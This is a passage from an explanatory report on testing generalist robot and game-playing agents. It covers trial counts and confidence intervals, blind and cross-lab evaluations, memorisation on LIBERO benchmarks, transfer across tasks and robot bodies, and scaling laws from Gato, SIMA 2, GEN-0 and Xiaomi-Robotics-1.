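The human players had experience with each game and worked under the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds. Players lost time to inattention, connection delays and awkward controls, and they did better when the team removed the limits. SiliconANGLE gives a single human figure without specifying whether it was measured with or without the time limits. Scoring close to people under a three-second limit partly reflects reaction speed. In tasks with several steps, the players also saw all the instructions at the start,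 while the agent received them one step at a time.

The results by skill are more useful than the average for judging what the agent could do. SIMA 2 was close to human level at interacting with things and managing objects, but further behind at gathering resources and fighting. To hunt a deer in the game Valheim, for example, a player has to creep up from downwind, attack quickly and often give chase.

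### How many trials a comparison needs

Each attempt on a real robot takes time, so robot results usually rest on far fewer runs than results from games. With so few runs, a small difference in success rate can mean very little, as in Gato's block-stacking test. Gato had been trained to stack red blocks on blue ones, but not with blocks of the shapes used in the test. With one set of three blocks, it succeeded in 49 of 200 trials (24.5%), while a policy trained only to stack blocks, also by behaviour cloning, succeeded in 23%.

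Suppose the stacking-only policy also had 200 trials, and so 46 successes. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment, is:

√(0.245 × 0.755 / 200 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 200) ≈ 0.043

The observed difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) of −6.8 to +9.8 points. The trials are therefore compatible with Gato being clearly worse than the specialist, clearly better or the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points, a tester would need about 12,600 trials of each policy. At 20 seconds per trial, that is 70 hours of stacking per policy, not counting the time to reset the blocks.

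Reed and colleagues reasonably claimed only that the two success rates were comparable. They gave the number of trials only for Gato. The specialist may have had a different number, since its rate on another set of blocks was 39.3%, which is not a whole number of successes out of 200. More trials of the specialist would not show whether the two rates differ, because Gato's own rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

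On that other set, Gato achieved 50.5%. With 200 trials each, the interval for the difference would run from about 1.5 to 21 points, so Gato would seem to be better. But the benchmark has five sets of blocks, and if the two policies were equally good, five independent comparisons at the 95% level would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With this correction, Gato's advantage is no longer significant.

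### Why prediction error is a poor substitute

Since trials are slow, a developer may prefer to measure how well the network predicts recorded actions that it did not see in training. This measure, called validation loss, needs no robot or game. Reed and colleagues left it out of their results because it did not correlate well with Gato's scores when it acted on held-out tasks.

Prediction loss is likely to be an imperfect measure of task performance. The loss is an average over all predicted tokens, so closing the gripper a moment too early may barely change it, even if the robot drops the block as a result. A policy that passes an obstacle on the left when the expert passed it on the right gets a higher loss for an equally good action. The loss also doesn't show whether the policy can recover from its own mistakes. Low prediction error is therefore a reason to run trials, but an assessor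 should not accept it as a substitute for them.

### Blind trials of robot policies

People who test their own robot can unintentionally influence the result, for example by placing an object where their preferred policy will find it easily. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute designed the tests in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* to prevent this. They trained policies for two-armed robots on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. For each task, they compared the pretrained model, fine-tuned on that task, with a policy of the same architecture trained on it from scratch. On tasks from the pretraining data, they also tested the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

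The tester set up the objects by matching the camera view to a reference image, then ran every policy from that starting position in random order, without knowing which policy was running. Each policy had 50 runs per task and condition on the real robot and usually 200 in simulation. The team reported on 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Earlier rounds of testing brought the total number of real runs to nearly 2,700, and other staff rechecked about 27% of these. In 2.3% of the runs they rechecked, they disagreed about whether the policy had succeeded.

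Only the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, is a generalist agent in the strict sense, because each fine-tuned version has its own weights. On tasks from its training data, the pretrained model succeeded at least some of the time under normal conditions. In simulation, its overall performance was statistically indistinguishable from the single-task policies' performance, though it was better on 3 of 16 tasks and worse on 4. On real robots under normal conditions, it performed worse overall than the single-task policies. The team suspected that the model was hard to steer with instructions because its language component was small. After the trials, they also discovered that some training data had been scaled incorrectly, though a smaller check in simulation suggested that this made little difference under normal conditions.

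The fine-tuned versions beat the single-task policies overall, but under normal conditions the advantage was detectable on only 3 of the 16 simulated tasks. When the team changed the lighting, camera positions and textures, it was detectable on 10. Tests that closely reproduce the training conditions can therefore miss much of the benefit of broad pretraining.

An average can also hide a severe failure on one task. In simulation, the version fine-tuned to turn a cup upside down succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, and in 89 of the 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. The other two policies did substantially better.

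The TRI LBM Team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. With 50 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, two policies must differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level, and many published improvements are smaller than that.

Two training runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality, and testing each policy more times does not remove that source of chance. *DexJoCo* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, used 1,650 test runs for each policy and setting, enough to estimate an average success rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. But its designers trained each policy only once per task and setting, so a lucky training run could still look like a better method. The best policy overall was π0.5, an earlier model in Physical Intelligence's series, and a much smaller network trained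 from scratch performed comparably. TRI LBM Team and Reed and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their own studies. Reed and colleagues considered it too expensive to repeat the full set of tests with several models.

### Ranking policies across laboratories

Toyota's method requires strictly controlled conditions, which limits the number of tasks and rooms. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let testers at seven universities, all using the same model of robot arm, arrange any scene they liked and write an instruction. A central server randomly assigned them two policies without revealing the names, and they ran both from closely matched starting positions. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, stated which one they preferred and explained why.

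To turn such preferences into a ranking, one can use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and estimates the chance that policy A beats policy B as:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

A policy has a 50% chance of beating one of equal ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is higher by 1. The standard model assumes that every comparison has the same conditions. Here, one pair of policies may face an easy task and another pair an impossible one, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty and for how well each policy suits each task.

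They collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also had the testers run the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in total, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favors the new method, though, because the reference ranking used the same scenes and testers as the comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones.

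For someone deciding on a release, the method has the practical advantage that outsiders can test a model without receiving its weights, because the policies run on their developers' servers. Its main drawback is that it only ranks policies against each other, so the best of seven may still fail too often to be useful. Because every scene is different, it is also badly suited to measuring how a single change, such as a new camera angle, affects performance. Atreya and colleagues had not tested how well the method withstands testers who deliberately give false ratings.

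### High scores from memorised movements

Even a precise success rate can be misleading if the test resembles the training data too closely. In 2025, leading policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and those success rates fell to zero. Some policies still reached for the usual spot when the target object had been replaced with something else, and also when the instruction was gibberish.

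In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven conditions, including the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's starting posture. Under modest changes, success rates fell from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further experiments indicated that the policies tended to ignore the instructions altogether, so this result is not evidence of good language understanding.

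The fall in success does not by itself prove memorisation, since a policy that has learned the task in general may still fail when the camera angle changes. The gibberish test is more direct. A policy that does the same thing whatever the instruction is not using the instruction, but it can still score well in a familiar scene because the scene alone reveals which movements to repeat. An assessor can easily check for this by giving the agent a blank or wrong instruction and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Toyota's simulation tests guarded against the problem by including many scenes that allowed several tasks from the same starting view, so the policy had to use the instruction to select the right one.

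### From average skill to reliability

Gato's scores are good evidence that one set of weights can hold hundreds of skills, most of them at more than half the level of the program it copied, which is enough for a proof of concept. The scores are much less informative about reliability, because each is an average over 50 runs that began, by default, with a successful demonstration in the prompt.

The number of runs limits what any such test can establish. If a robot succeeds in all of 50 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 94%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is at least 99%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, and that covers only one task under one set of conditions. At 20 seconds each, the trials for one task would take less than two hours, but the trials for all 596 of Gato's control tasks would take about six weeks of nonstop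 running. Developers can run simulated tasks in parallel, but with physical robots they will have to choose which skills to test this thoroughly. It makes sense to start with the skills where a failure would do the most damage, and for these the tester should record what happened in each failed run as well as the number of failures.

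## Testing transfer to new tasks, worlds and robots

Users will eventually ask a generalist agent to do something outside its training, perhaps with a new robot or in a new building. A generalist should have an advantage over a specialist here, because what it learned in one task may help with the next. This effect is called transfer, and it can also be negative, when earlier training makes a new task harder to learn. The evidence for transfer is more mixed than the evidence for skill on trained tasks, and the results depend heavily on what developers compare the agent with.

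### How a transfer test works

The tester first removes a task from the training data. They then train several models that differ only in their pretraining, fine-tune each one on the same few demonstrations of the missing task, and compare the scores. Reed and colleagues did this for Gato with four kinds of pretraining:

- all of Gato's data except the held-out tasks
- data from the new task's own domain only (for an Atari game, other Atari games)
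- text and images only, without any control data
- none, so that the network started from random weights

If S(D, n) is the score of a model pretrained on data D and fine-tuned on n demonstrations, two differences matter most:

Benefit of pretraining = S(all, n) − S(none, n)

Benefit of the other domains = S(all, n) − S(same domain, n)

Developers often report only a comparison with an untrained network, which can't show that the agent had to be a generalist. Suppose an agent trained on robot arms, games and web pages learns to open an unfamiliar drawer from ten demonstrations, while an untrained network never learns to open it. A model trained only on fifty other drawers might have learned just as quickly as the generalist.

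The full comparison takes a lot of compute because each kind of pretraining requires a separate model. Reed and colleagues therefore used a version of Gato with 364 million weights, less than a third of the full size. They fine-tuned it instead of prompting it because a useful demonstration would not fit in its context.

For each task, they drew 1,000 demonstrations at random from the 2,000 best, then took smaller and smaller subsets, down to a single demonstration. They did this three times and averaged the results. During fine-tuning, they evaluated the agent every 100 training steps by running it 10 times. The final score was the highest average over five consecutive evaluations.

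This way of scoring probably produces scores that are too high. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% throughout fine-tuning. An average over 50 runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and 10,000 training steps contain 20 separate blocks of 50 runs. The best of the 20 will typically be about 63% by chance. The comparison between the four kinds of pretraining is still useful, because all four had the same advantage. The method also takes 1,000 test runs to find the best version of the agent, which is impractical for someone with ten demonstrations and a physical robot.

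### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues held out one task from each of four domains, and got a different pattern in almost every one.

| Held-out task | All data compared with same-domain data | Text and images only, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing a pole upright by moving a cart) | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly (fit a part onto a peg with a simulated arm) | Slightly better | Worse |
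| Apples (collect green apples, then a gold one, in a 3D level) | No visible difference | Better |
| Atari Boxing | Both did worse than no pretraining | Worse |

Cartpole is the best evidence for a generalist, because the model did better with data from other domains than with data from cartpole's own domain alone. The advantage was smaller in assembly but appeared with every number of demonstrations. Pretraining on captioned photographs did not help with either task, which is unsurprising because neither uses camera images.

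In the apple task, pretraining on other DM Lab levels alone brought the agent close to the maximum reward of 19. That left almost no room for data from other domains to improve the score, so this result gives little evidence about whether such data would help with a harder task. Text and images did help here, and Reed and colleagues suggested that the levels look natural enough for knowledge from photographs to carry over.

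Boxing is a case of negative transfer. The network that started from random weights seemed to do better than every pretrained version, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspected that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cited Rusu and others, who had found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in visuals, controls and strategy.

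Four tasks are too few to estimate how often pretraining helps. The experiment also used only one pretrained model of each kind, so a small difference like the one in assembly could be partly luck. It still shows that a developer can't assume transfer will be positive, even between tasks from the same domain.

### Stacking blocks in a new order

Gato's robot results look much stronger. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned the full-size agent on demonstrations with blocks of new shapes. After 10 episodes, or 200 seconds of robot time, it matched the expert program that had supplied the demonstrations. With 100 or 1,000 episodes it did better than the expert, which simple copying would not normally achieve. This may be because the team had changed the training for this experiment so that the agent also learned how well each episode had gone.

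However, only the shapes of the blocks were new. The robot and the task of stacking a red block on a blue one were the same as in Gato's training, so ten episodes were enough to adjust a skill it already had.

The second experiment changed the goal to stacking the blue block on the green one. A person guided the robot through 500 demonstrations with a 3D mouse, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of trials, while a policy trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5% (1 of 200). That policy usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but it almost never made a stable stack.

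This difference is far too large to be chance, so pretraining helped a lot, but the result doesn't show which part of the pretraining was responsible. Gato had already learned from about 400,000 episodes of stacking red on blue, most of them simulated, which requires nearly the same movements. Adding simulated blue-on-green demonstrations to the fine-tuning data also improved performance, so a fair comparison would have to give the untrained policy these as well.

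The team came closer to isolating the cause by repeating the test in simulation with new block shapes, using the 364-million-weight model and several kinds of pretraining. The version pretrained only on data from the same domain did best overall. It matched a comparison policy trained by another method after one demonstration and beat it with more. A version pretrained only on DM Control Suite, where the agent moves simulated bodies, also beat the version pretrained on the full mixture, both before fine-tuning and with a lot of fine-tuning data. For block stacking, relevant experience was more useful to a network of this size than broad experience. Reed and colleagues concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robot tasks.

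### Pooling data from different robots

A laboratory that buys a new robot usually has no recordings of it, but it would need to make far fewer if recordings of other robots could help. The first large attempt to use recordings this way was *Open X-Embodiment* (Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, 2023), for which 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers trained two existing Google policies, RT-1 and RT-2, on a mixture of this data to produce RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

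The benefit depended on how much data a robot already had. For robots with small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own machines. For robots with plenty of data, it did no better than the same network trained on each robot's data alone. The much larger RT-2-X improved on this, so the smaller network was probably limited by its capacity.

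To test where the benefit came from, the researchers also had Google's robot attempt skills that were missing from its own recordings but present in those of a different arm. RT-2 succeeded in about 27% of trials and RT-2-X in about 76%. When they left the other arm's recordings out of the training data, RT-2-X's success rate fell to about 43%. This is strong evidence that the Google robot learned some skills from recordings of the other arm.

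Results were weaker when the bodies had less in common. *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) introduced CrossFormer, a single network trained on 900,000 recordings from 20 bodies, including robot arms, wheeled robots and four-legged walkers. It performed about as well as policies trained for each robot separately, but its developers did not find that training on other bodies significantly improved performance. A developer may still prefer a single network because it is easier to maintain than twenty.

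A plan made for one body may be impossible for another. Hoepner and colleagues studied this problem with grid-world agents that had different subsets of 18 possible moves. To let the agents share recordings, they divided control between two models. A planner, shared by all the agents, generates the next three observations an agent should see on its way to the goal. A small model made for each agent then works out which of its actions leads from one observation to the next. The planner can learn from every agent's recordings, and only the small model has to learn a particular agent's controls.

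The shared planner still needs information about which moves the agent can make. Hoepner and colleagues compared three ways of providing it. A random identification code works only for agents in the training data, because it contains no information about a new agent's abilities. A list of available actions can also describe a new combination of familiar moves. The third option is a short example of the agent using each of its actions.

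Training on pooled recordings from six agents improved task completion by up to 42.20% compared with training on one agent's recordings. This is positive transfer, but the pooled dataset was also larger, six times the size if each agent contributed equally. An equally large dataset from the right agent alone might have helped more.

### Motion transfer

In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5, a model that works on several different robots, according to The Robot Report's *Gemini Robotics 1.5 enables agentic experiences, explains Google DeepMind* (2025). The company calls its techniques for carrying skills from one robot body to another "motion transfer". In its main example, described in the news summary *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI*, skills learned with the simple grippers of the Aloha 2 robot carried over to the more complex hands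 of the humanoid Apollo without special tuning.

This is harder than transferring a skill between two similar arms. Copying the joint movements would not work, because a gripper only opens and closes while a hand has to coordinate several fingers. The model has to carry over something more general, such as where to hold an object and what should happen to it. To measure the effect, a tester would train the model with and without the Aloha recordings and compare the humanoid's performance, as the RT-X researchers did with their second arm.

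Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller model released in July 2026 that runs on the robot itself, uses the same techniques. Parada reported that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different from those of the robots it was trained on. She named three platforms, Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, also gives the figure of fewer than 200 examples, but without "typically".

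Parada's announcement contains no success rates for the adapted robots and no comparison with a model trained from scratch on the same examples, so it is unclear how well the robots performed or how much of their skill came from earlier training. The number of examples still matters for a release decision. If 200 are enough, anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to run it on a robot its developer never tested, after perhaps a day of collecting data.

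### SIMA 2 in unseen games

SIMA 2's usual tests start from saved game states not in its training data, but the menus, maps and items are familiar. For a harder test, SIMA Team held out two entire games, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA. For Minecraft, the team selected 50 tasks in fighting, gathering and crafting, and ran each with 15 random starting conditions.

SIMA 2's average success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both Minecraft and ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, while SIMA 1 managed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up something right next to it, but SIMA 2 could find a campfire, recognise it and report that it had arrived.

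The 26 categories are better evidence of the variety of things SIMA 2 can sometimes do than of how reliably it does them, and should not be read as a 52% success rate. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a category to count, a task the agent completes only 5% of the time has a 54% chance of counting (1 − 0.95^15).

The team also tested people who had played video games before, but never Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. SIMA Team concluded that the agent was approaching the level of a person new to the game, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. People also improved so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks. An agent with fixed weights and a short memory doesn't improve like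 this, so a person would soon be well ahead.

It is hard to tell how new these games were to SIMA 2. Its training games included Valheim, a Viking survival game like ASKA, and shared many of ASKA's basic activities, such as gathering resources and crafting tools. The team pointed out that Gemini, the model SIMA 2 is built on, would have learned about Minecraft from the internet. They chose ASKA partly because it was recent, but it had been publicly available for over a year when the paper appeared, so Gemini may have had some information about it too.

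The comparison with SIMA 1 doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement either, because the base model and the training method both changed. Running the untuned Gemini models in ASKA and Minecraft would show how much of the result came from Gemini's general knowledge and how much from training on other games, but the team reported results for those models only in the training environments.

SIMA Team also tried SIMA 2 in less familiar settings. In The Gunk, a game with a dark alien landscape, a person gave the agent instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes. The game has an unusual suction tool, and the agent worked out from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the left mouse button to use it. The agent could also walk to landmarks in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive scenes from a description.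 These examples show that the agent can cope with very different visuals, but they are selected successes, and the team didn't measure how often it fails.

### Learning a new game by practice

An agent can also learn a new world after its initial training. SIMA Team set up a loop in which one Gemini model suggests a task based on the current scene, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trains SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts and repeats the process. No one has to demonstrate anything or write a program to check success.

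In the first experiment, the agent practised a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first, it reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for several hours.

This is evidence of learning but not of transfer, because the agent was tested on the tasks it had practised. Gemini-based scoring supplied both the training signal and the final result, so, as with the automatic checks in the training games, a high score may not mean real success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

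Two further experiments avoid some of these problems. In one, the task-setting model chose tasks to help the agent progress in ASKA, including practice with a crafting menu it had struggled with. A person then started a game and told the agent what to do. The improved agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. Anyone can see a shelter in the game, so this success does not depend on Gemini's scores.

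The other experiment used Genie 3 to test transfer directly. SIMA 2 practised finding things in city scenes, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team then tested it in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. It improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on more than half of the nature tasks. Most tasks involved finding the way to something, so the result doesn't show whether practice transfers for skills like building or fighting.

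Self-improvement also limits how long a test result remains valid. If a developer gives users the whole practice loop along with the agent, the agent may develop skills it lacked during testing.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how similar the worlds look to the network. Gato's small image-processing network had to learn from its training data, little of which resembled Boxing. SIMA Team suspected that Minecraft's abstract, blocky look was one reason for SIMA 1's poor results in that game. SIMA 2 started with a model that could already recognise a campfire in many styles. Better pretrained vision should therefore make visual differences less of an obstacle, as GPT-6 Astra's results on robots also suggest.

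Transfer also depends on whether actions have similar effects across tasks. Most 3D games use the same keys to walk forward and the mouse to turn the view, so a movement learned in one game is useful in the next. Atari games all use the same joystick button, but it may fire a laser in one game and throw a punch in another, so an agent may have to unlearn a habit before it can learn the right one. Robot arms are an intermediate case, since two arms can follow a similar path to a cup even if their joints have to move differently.

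The balance of the training data can hide a benefit from transfer or create an apparent one. Simulated and real block stacking made up less than 3% of Gato's training mixture. If a stacking-only model trained for the same number of steps, it would have had almost 38 times as much training on stacking. Its better result could therefore come from the extra training, and wouldn't prove that the other domains did harm. A larger network or longer training might have let Gato learn as much about stacking as the stacking-only model did.

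Finally, studies use different baselines, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Gato's 60% is far above its baseline's 0.5%, but that baseline had never controlled a robot before. In the simulated experiment, where the baseline had already practised stacking, the generalist's advantage disappeared. RT-1-X compared well with methods trained on small datasets but was unremarkable next to a network trained on plenty of data.

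### Telling transfer from extra data

Adding recordings from other robots usually makes the dataset larger and the training longer, and either change could improve a model. A tester can separate these effects with a few comparisons.

| Comparison | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model against an untrained one, with the same demonstrations | Some part of the earlier training helped |
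| All domains against the same domain, with equal practice in that domain | The other domains helped |
| A robot's own data plus other robots' data, against its own data alone | The borrowed data is worth having |
| Training with one source against training without it | That particular source helped |
| Relevant data against the same amount of unrelated data | The content helped, beyond any effect of size or training time |

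Another useful measure of transfer is how many demonstrations from other robots it takes to match one of the robot's own. Suppose a robot with 1,000 demonstrations of its own succeeds in 50% of trials, and adding 5,000 from other robots raises this to 65%. If 1,000 more of its own would also have raised it to 65%, five demonstrations from other robots help as much as one of its own. The other robots' data is still worth using if it is already available, but it is a poor substitute if someone has to collect it. Runway made a similar comparison in its video pretraining experiment, keeping the amount of video fixed and changing only its source.

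GEN-1.5 succeeded after fine-tuning on a few minutes of data per task. Judging this result requires a demanding baseline, because an untrained network would probably learn almost nothing from so little data and would be easy to beat. A more informative baseline would be a model pretrained on the same number of hours of data, with no tasks that resemble the test.

It is hard to be sure that a task is new when the training dataset is very large. Nobody can watch all the recordings used to train a model like GEN-1 to check whether someone folds a similar box. Developers can search the data for the closest matches to each test task and report the results by degree of similarity. An outside tester without access to the data can build objects for the test, such as a latch that opens in an unusual direction. If the agent handles ordinary latches well but fails on that one, it has probably learned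 a particular movement rather than how latches work.

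## What a larger model adds and what it costs to run

Based on the trend they had seen, Reed and colleagues predicted at the end of their paper on Gato that performance on every task, including conversation, would rise with more weights, data and computation. Anyone releasing an agent needs to know whether this is right, because a larger successor built the same way may soon do things the current version can't. A larger model also costs more to train and usually takes longer to respond, and a robot that responds too late may be useless or dangerous.

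### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. It is usually a power law, y = ax^b, so multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by the same factor. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, used this form for the training loss:

L(C) = c₀ · C^(−c) + E

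C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became, since even a perfect model can't predict exactly which button a person will press next. The constants c₀, c and E come from the fit.

To find a scaling law, researchers train models of several sizes and record how each one's loss falls during training. Small models have lower loss at first because they process more data for the same computation, but larger ones overtake them later. Researchers fit the law to only the best model at each level of computation. Suppose the best loss is 1.0 above the floor after 10^18 operations and 0.8 above it after 10^19. Each tenfold increase in computation then removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the law predicts a gap of 0.64 after 10^20.

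The same runs show how to divide a computing budget between weights and data. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed. For language models, it is best to increase both in equal proportion, so ten times the computation calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

### Gato at three sizes

DeepMind trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights and tracked each model's average expert-normalised score on the training tasks. For the same number of tokens processed, larger models scored significantly higher.

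This is good evidence that more weights helped within that range, but weak evidence about a model ten times larger. A curve that levels off has three adjustable constants, like the formula above, so it can fit three points exactly, with no points left to test it. If the three models had averaged 45%, 55% and 61% (invented figures), the curve would level off at about 86%. If the middle model had scored 57% instead, the curve would level off at about 65%, and a much larger Gato would hardly be worth building. A two-percentage-point difference could be luck, since the published scores come from a single model of each size, although the team saw no significant differences between models when it repeated parts of its tests.

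Some of Gato's tasks did not need a large network. Reed and colleagues trained a 79-million-weight model on Meta-World alone, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts across all 50. Gato's extra weights may therefore have helped mainly by giving it room for many unrelated skills. Larger models also needed fewer demonstrations when the team fine-tuned them on new block shapes.

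### Scaling laws for copying people

Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft Research had enough data to fit scaling curves. They used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online game in which two teams of four fight each other. Some of their networks learned to predict the player's next action (behaviour cloning), and others learned to predict the next image (world models). The best way to use ten times more computation depended on the task and on how the network received each image.

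| The network predicts | Form of each image | Weights grow by | Data grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next image | 256 tokens | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| The next image | 540 tokens | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| The player's action | 540 tokens | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| The player's action | One list of numbers | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

Gato is closest to the third row, where the law is least certain. In that setup, 16 of the 556 tokens in each timestep are actions, so about 3% of the sequence counts towards the loss. The proportion is almost the same for Gato's stacking robot, at 5 tokens in 156. With so little to learn from in each timestep, the models improved for a long time, and most runs ended before they levelled off, so Pearce and colleagues had to use a fitting method that makes much stronger assumptions. Their results for this setup also don't quite agree with each other. The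 best size grows 5.5 times, from 2 million weights for 10^18 operations to 11 million for 10^19, but the fitted law implies that it should grow 2.1 times.

They tested one of their laws by training a world model with 894 million weights, using ten times more computation than any run used to fit the law. The model's size and amount of data matched the prediction well, but its loss was slightly worse than predicted. They did not run this test for behaviour cloning.

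A lower loss is also useful only if the agent plays better. Pearce and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments on Atari games and the game NetHack, and found that lower loss went with higher scores, with correlations stronger than −0.94. Reed and colleagues had found no good correlation on Gato's held-out tasks. One difference is that the models in the experiments with strong correlations never trained on the same data twice, whereas Gato trained on some recordings many times and could lower its loss by memorising them.

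### GEN-0 and the size of the dataset

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes the largest published test of scaling on real robots that year. The company trained models on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, and compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion weights on a long task it had kept out of training. The 1-billion model soon stopped improving, which the company calls "ossification", while the two larger models kept improving as training continued.

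Gato has 1.18 billion weights, close to the size at which the other network stalled. The two networks and their data differ too much to conclude that Gato had reached its limit, but the result is a reason not to judge the approach by Gato's scores alone.

For the larger models, Generalist AI fitted a law for the error on a task after fine-tuning, given the amount D of pretraining data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

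If α were 0.1, ten times the recordings would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take roughly a thousand times as many. The error can't keep shrinking towards zero as the data grows, because two people fold the same shirt in different ways and no model can predict both exactly. The law doesn't include this limit, so it is more reliable near the amounts of data the company tested than at the billion recordings in its forecast.

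In blind trials on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often when they had only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, required the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task recordings, so scale had not removed the need for task-specific data.

### More data or more weights

By mid-2026, one study had varied both and measured success in unfamiliar rooms. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that learned mostly from people using handheld grippers fitted with cameras, so most of its data could be collected without a robot. The full dataset has over 100,000 hours. For the scaling tests, the team pretrained models on up to 20,000 hours, trained them further on robot data, and tested them on tidying shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying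 sofas.

| Weights | Hours of pretraining on movement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | None | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

The Xiaomi team concluded that data was the main bottleneck, because the amount of data affected prediction error more than model size did. The success rates support this conclusion less clearly. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 points, while roughly doubling the model's size added 14 points the first time and 4 the second. The first 2,500 hours of data helped by far the most, and a developer with no movement data would gain more from collecting some than from any of these increases in size.

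These differences are also uncertain. On shoes, the three model sizes succeeded in 58%, 75% and 92% of trials, which would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12. With so few trials, the increase from 75% to 92% could easily be due to chance.

Data is harder to buy than computation. *HumanScale* (2026), a study of pretraining on video of people, notes that every robot recording requires a machine, an operator and a prepared task. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), adds that robot recordings are so similar that much of any dataset behaves like repeated data. A scaling law borrowed from language models will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit of more data. The survey also notes that figures for training computation leave out operators' time and robot hours. At an assumed $20 per recorded hour, GEN-0's dataset would have cost $5.4 million to collect.

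### Starting from a much larger pretrained model

A developer who can't get more robot data can start from a model that has learned more from images and text. Yu and colleagues tested this with ScaleVLA. They kept the action network and the robot demonstrations the same and changed only the frozen model behind the action network, from 2 billion to 552 billion weights. The largest model had the best average on every simulated benchmark. On the altered tasks of LIBERO-PRO, it succeeded in 45.1% of attempts, and no smaller model exceeded 31.3%.

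Between those extremes, results don't improve steadily with size. In one family of models, success on LIBERO-PRO fell from 29.3% at 2 billion weights to 22.8% at 32 billion. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, with 100 demonstrations per task, every model from 2 to 32 billion weights scored between 43% and 46%, and the 552-billion model scored 55%. If size were the main cause of that lead, the sixteenfold increase from 2 to 32 billion should have helped more. The largest model comes from a different developer, DeepSeek, and received 568 tokens per observation while the others received 212, so better training or a more detailed view may explain part of its lead.

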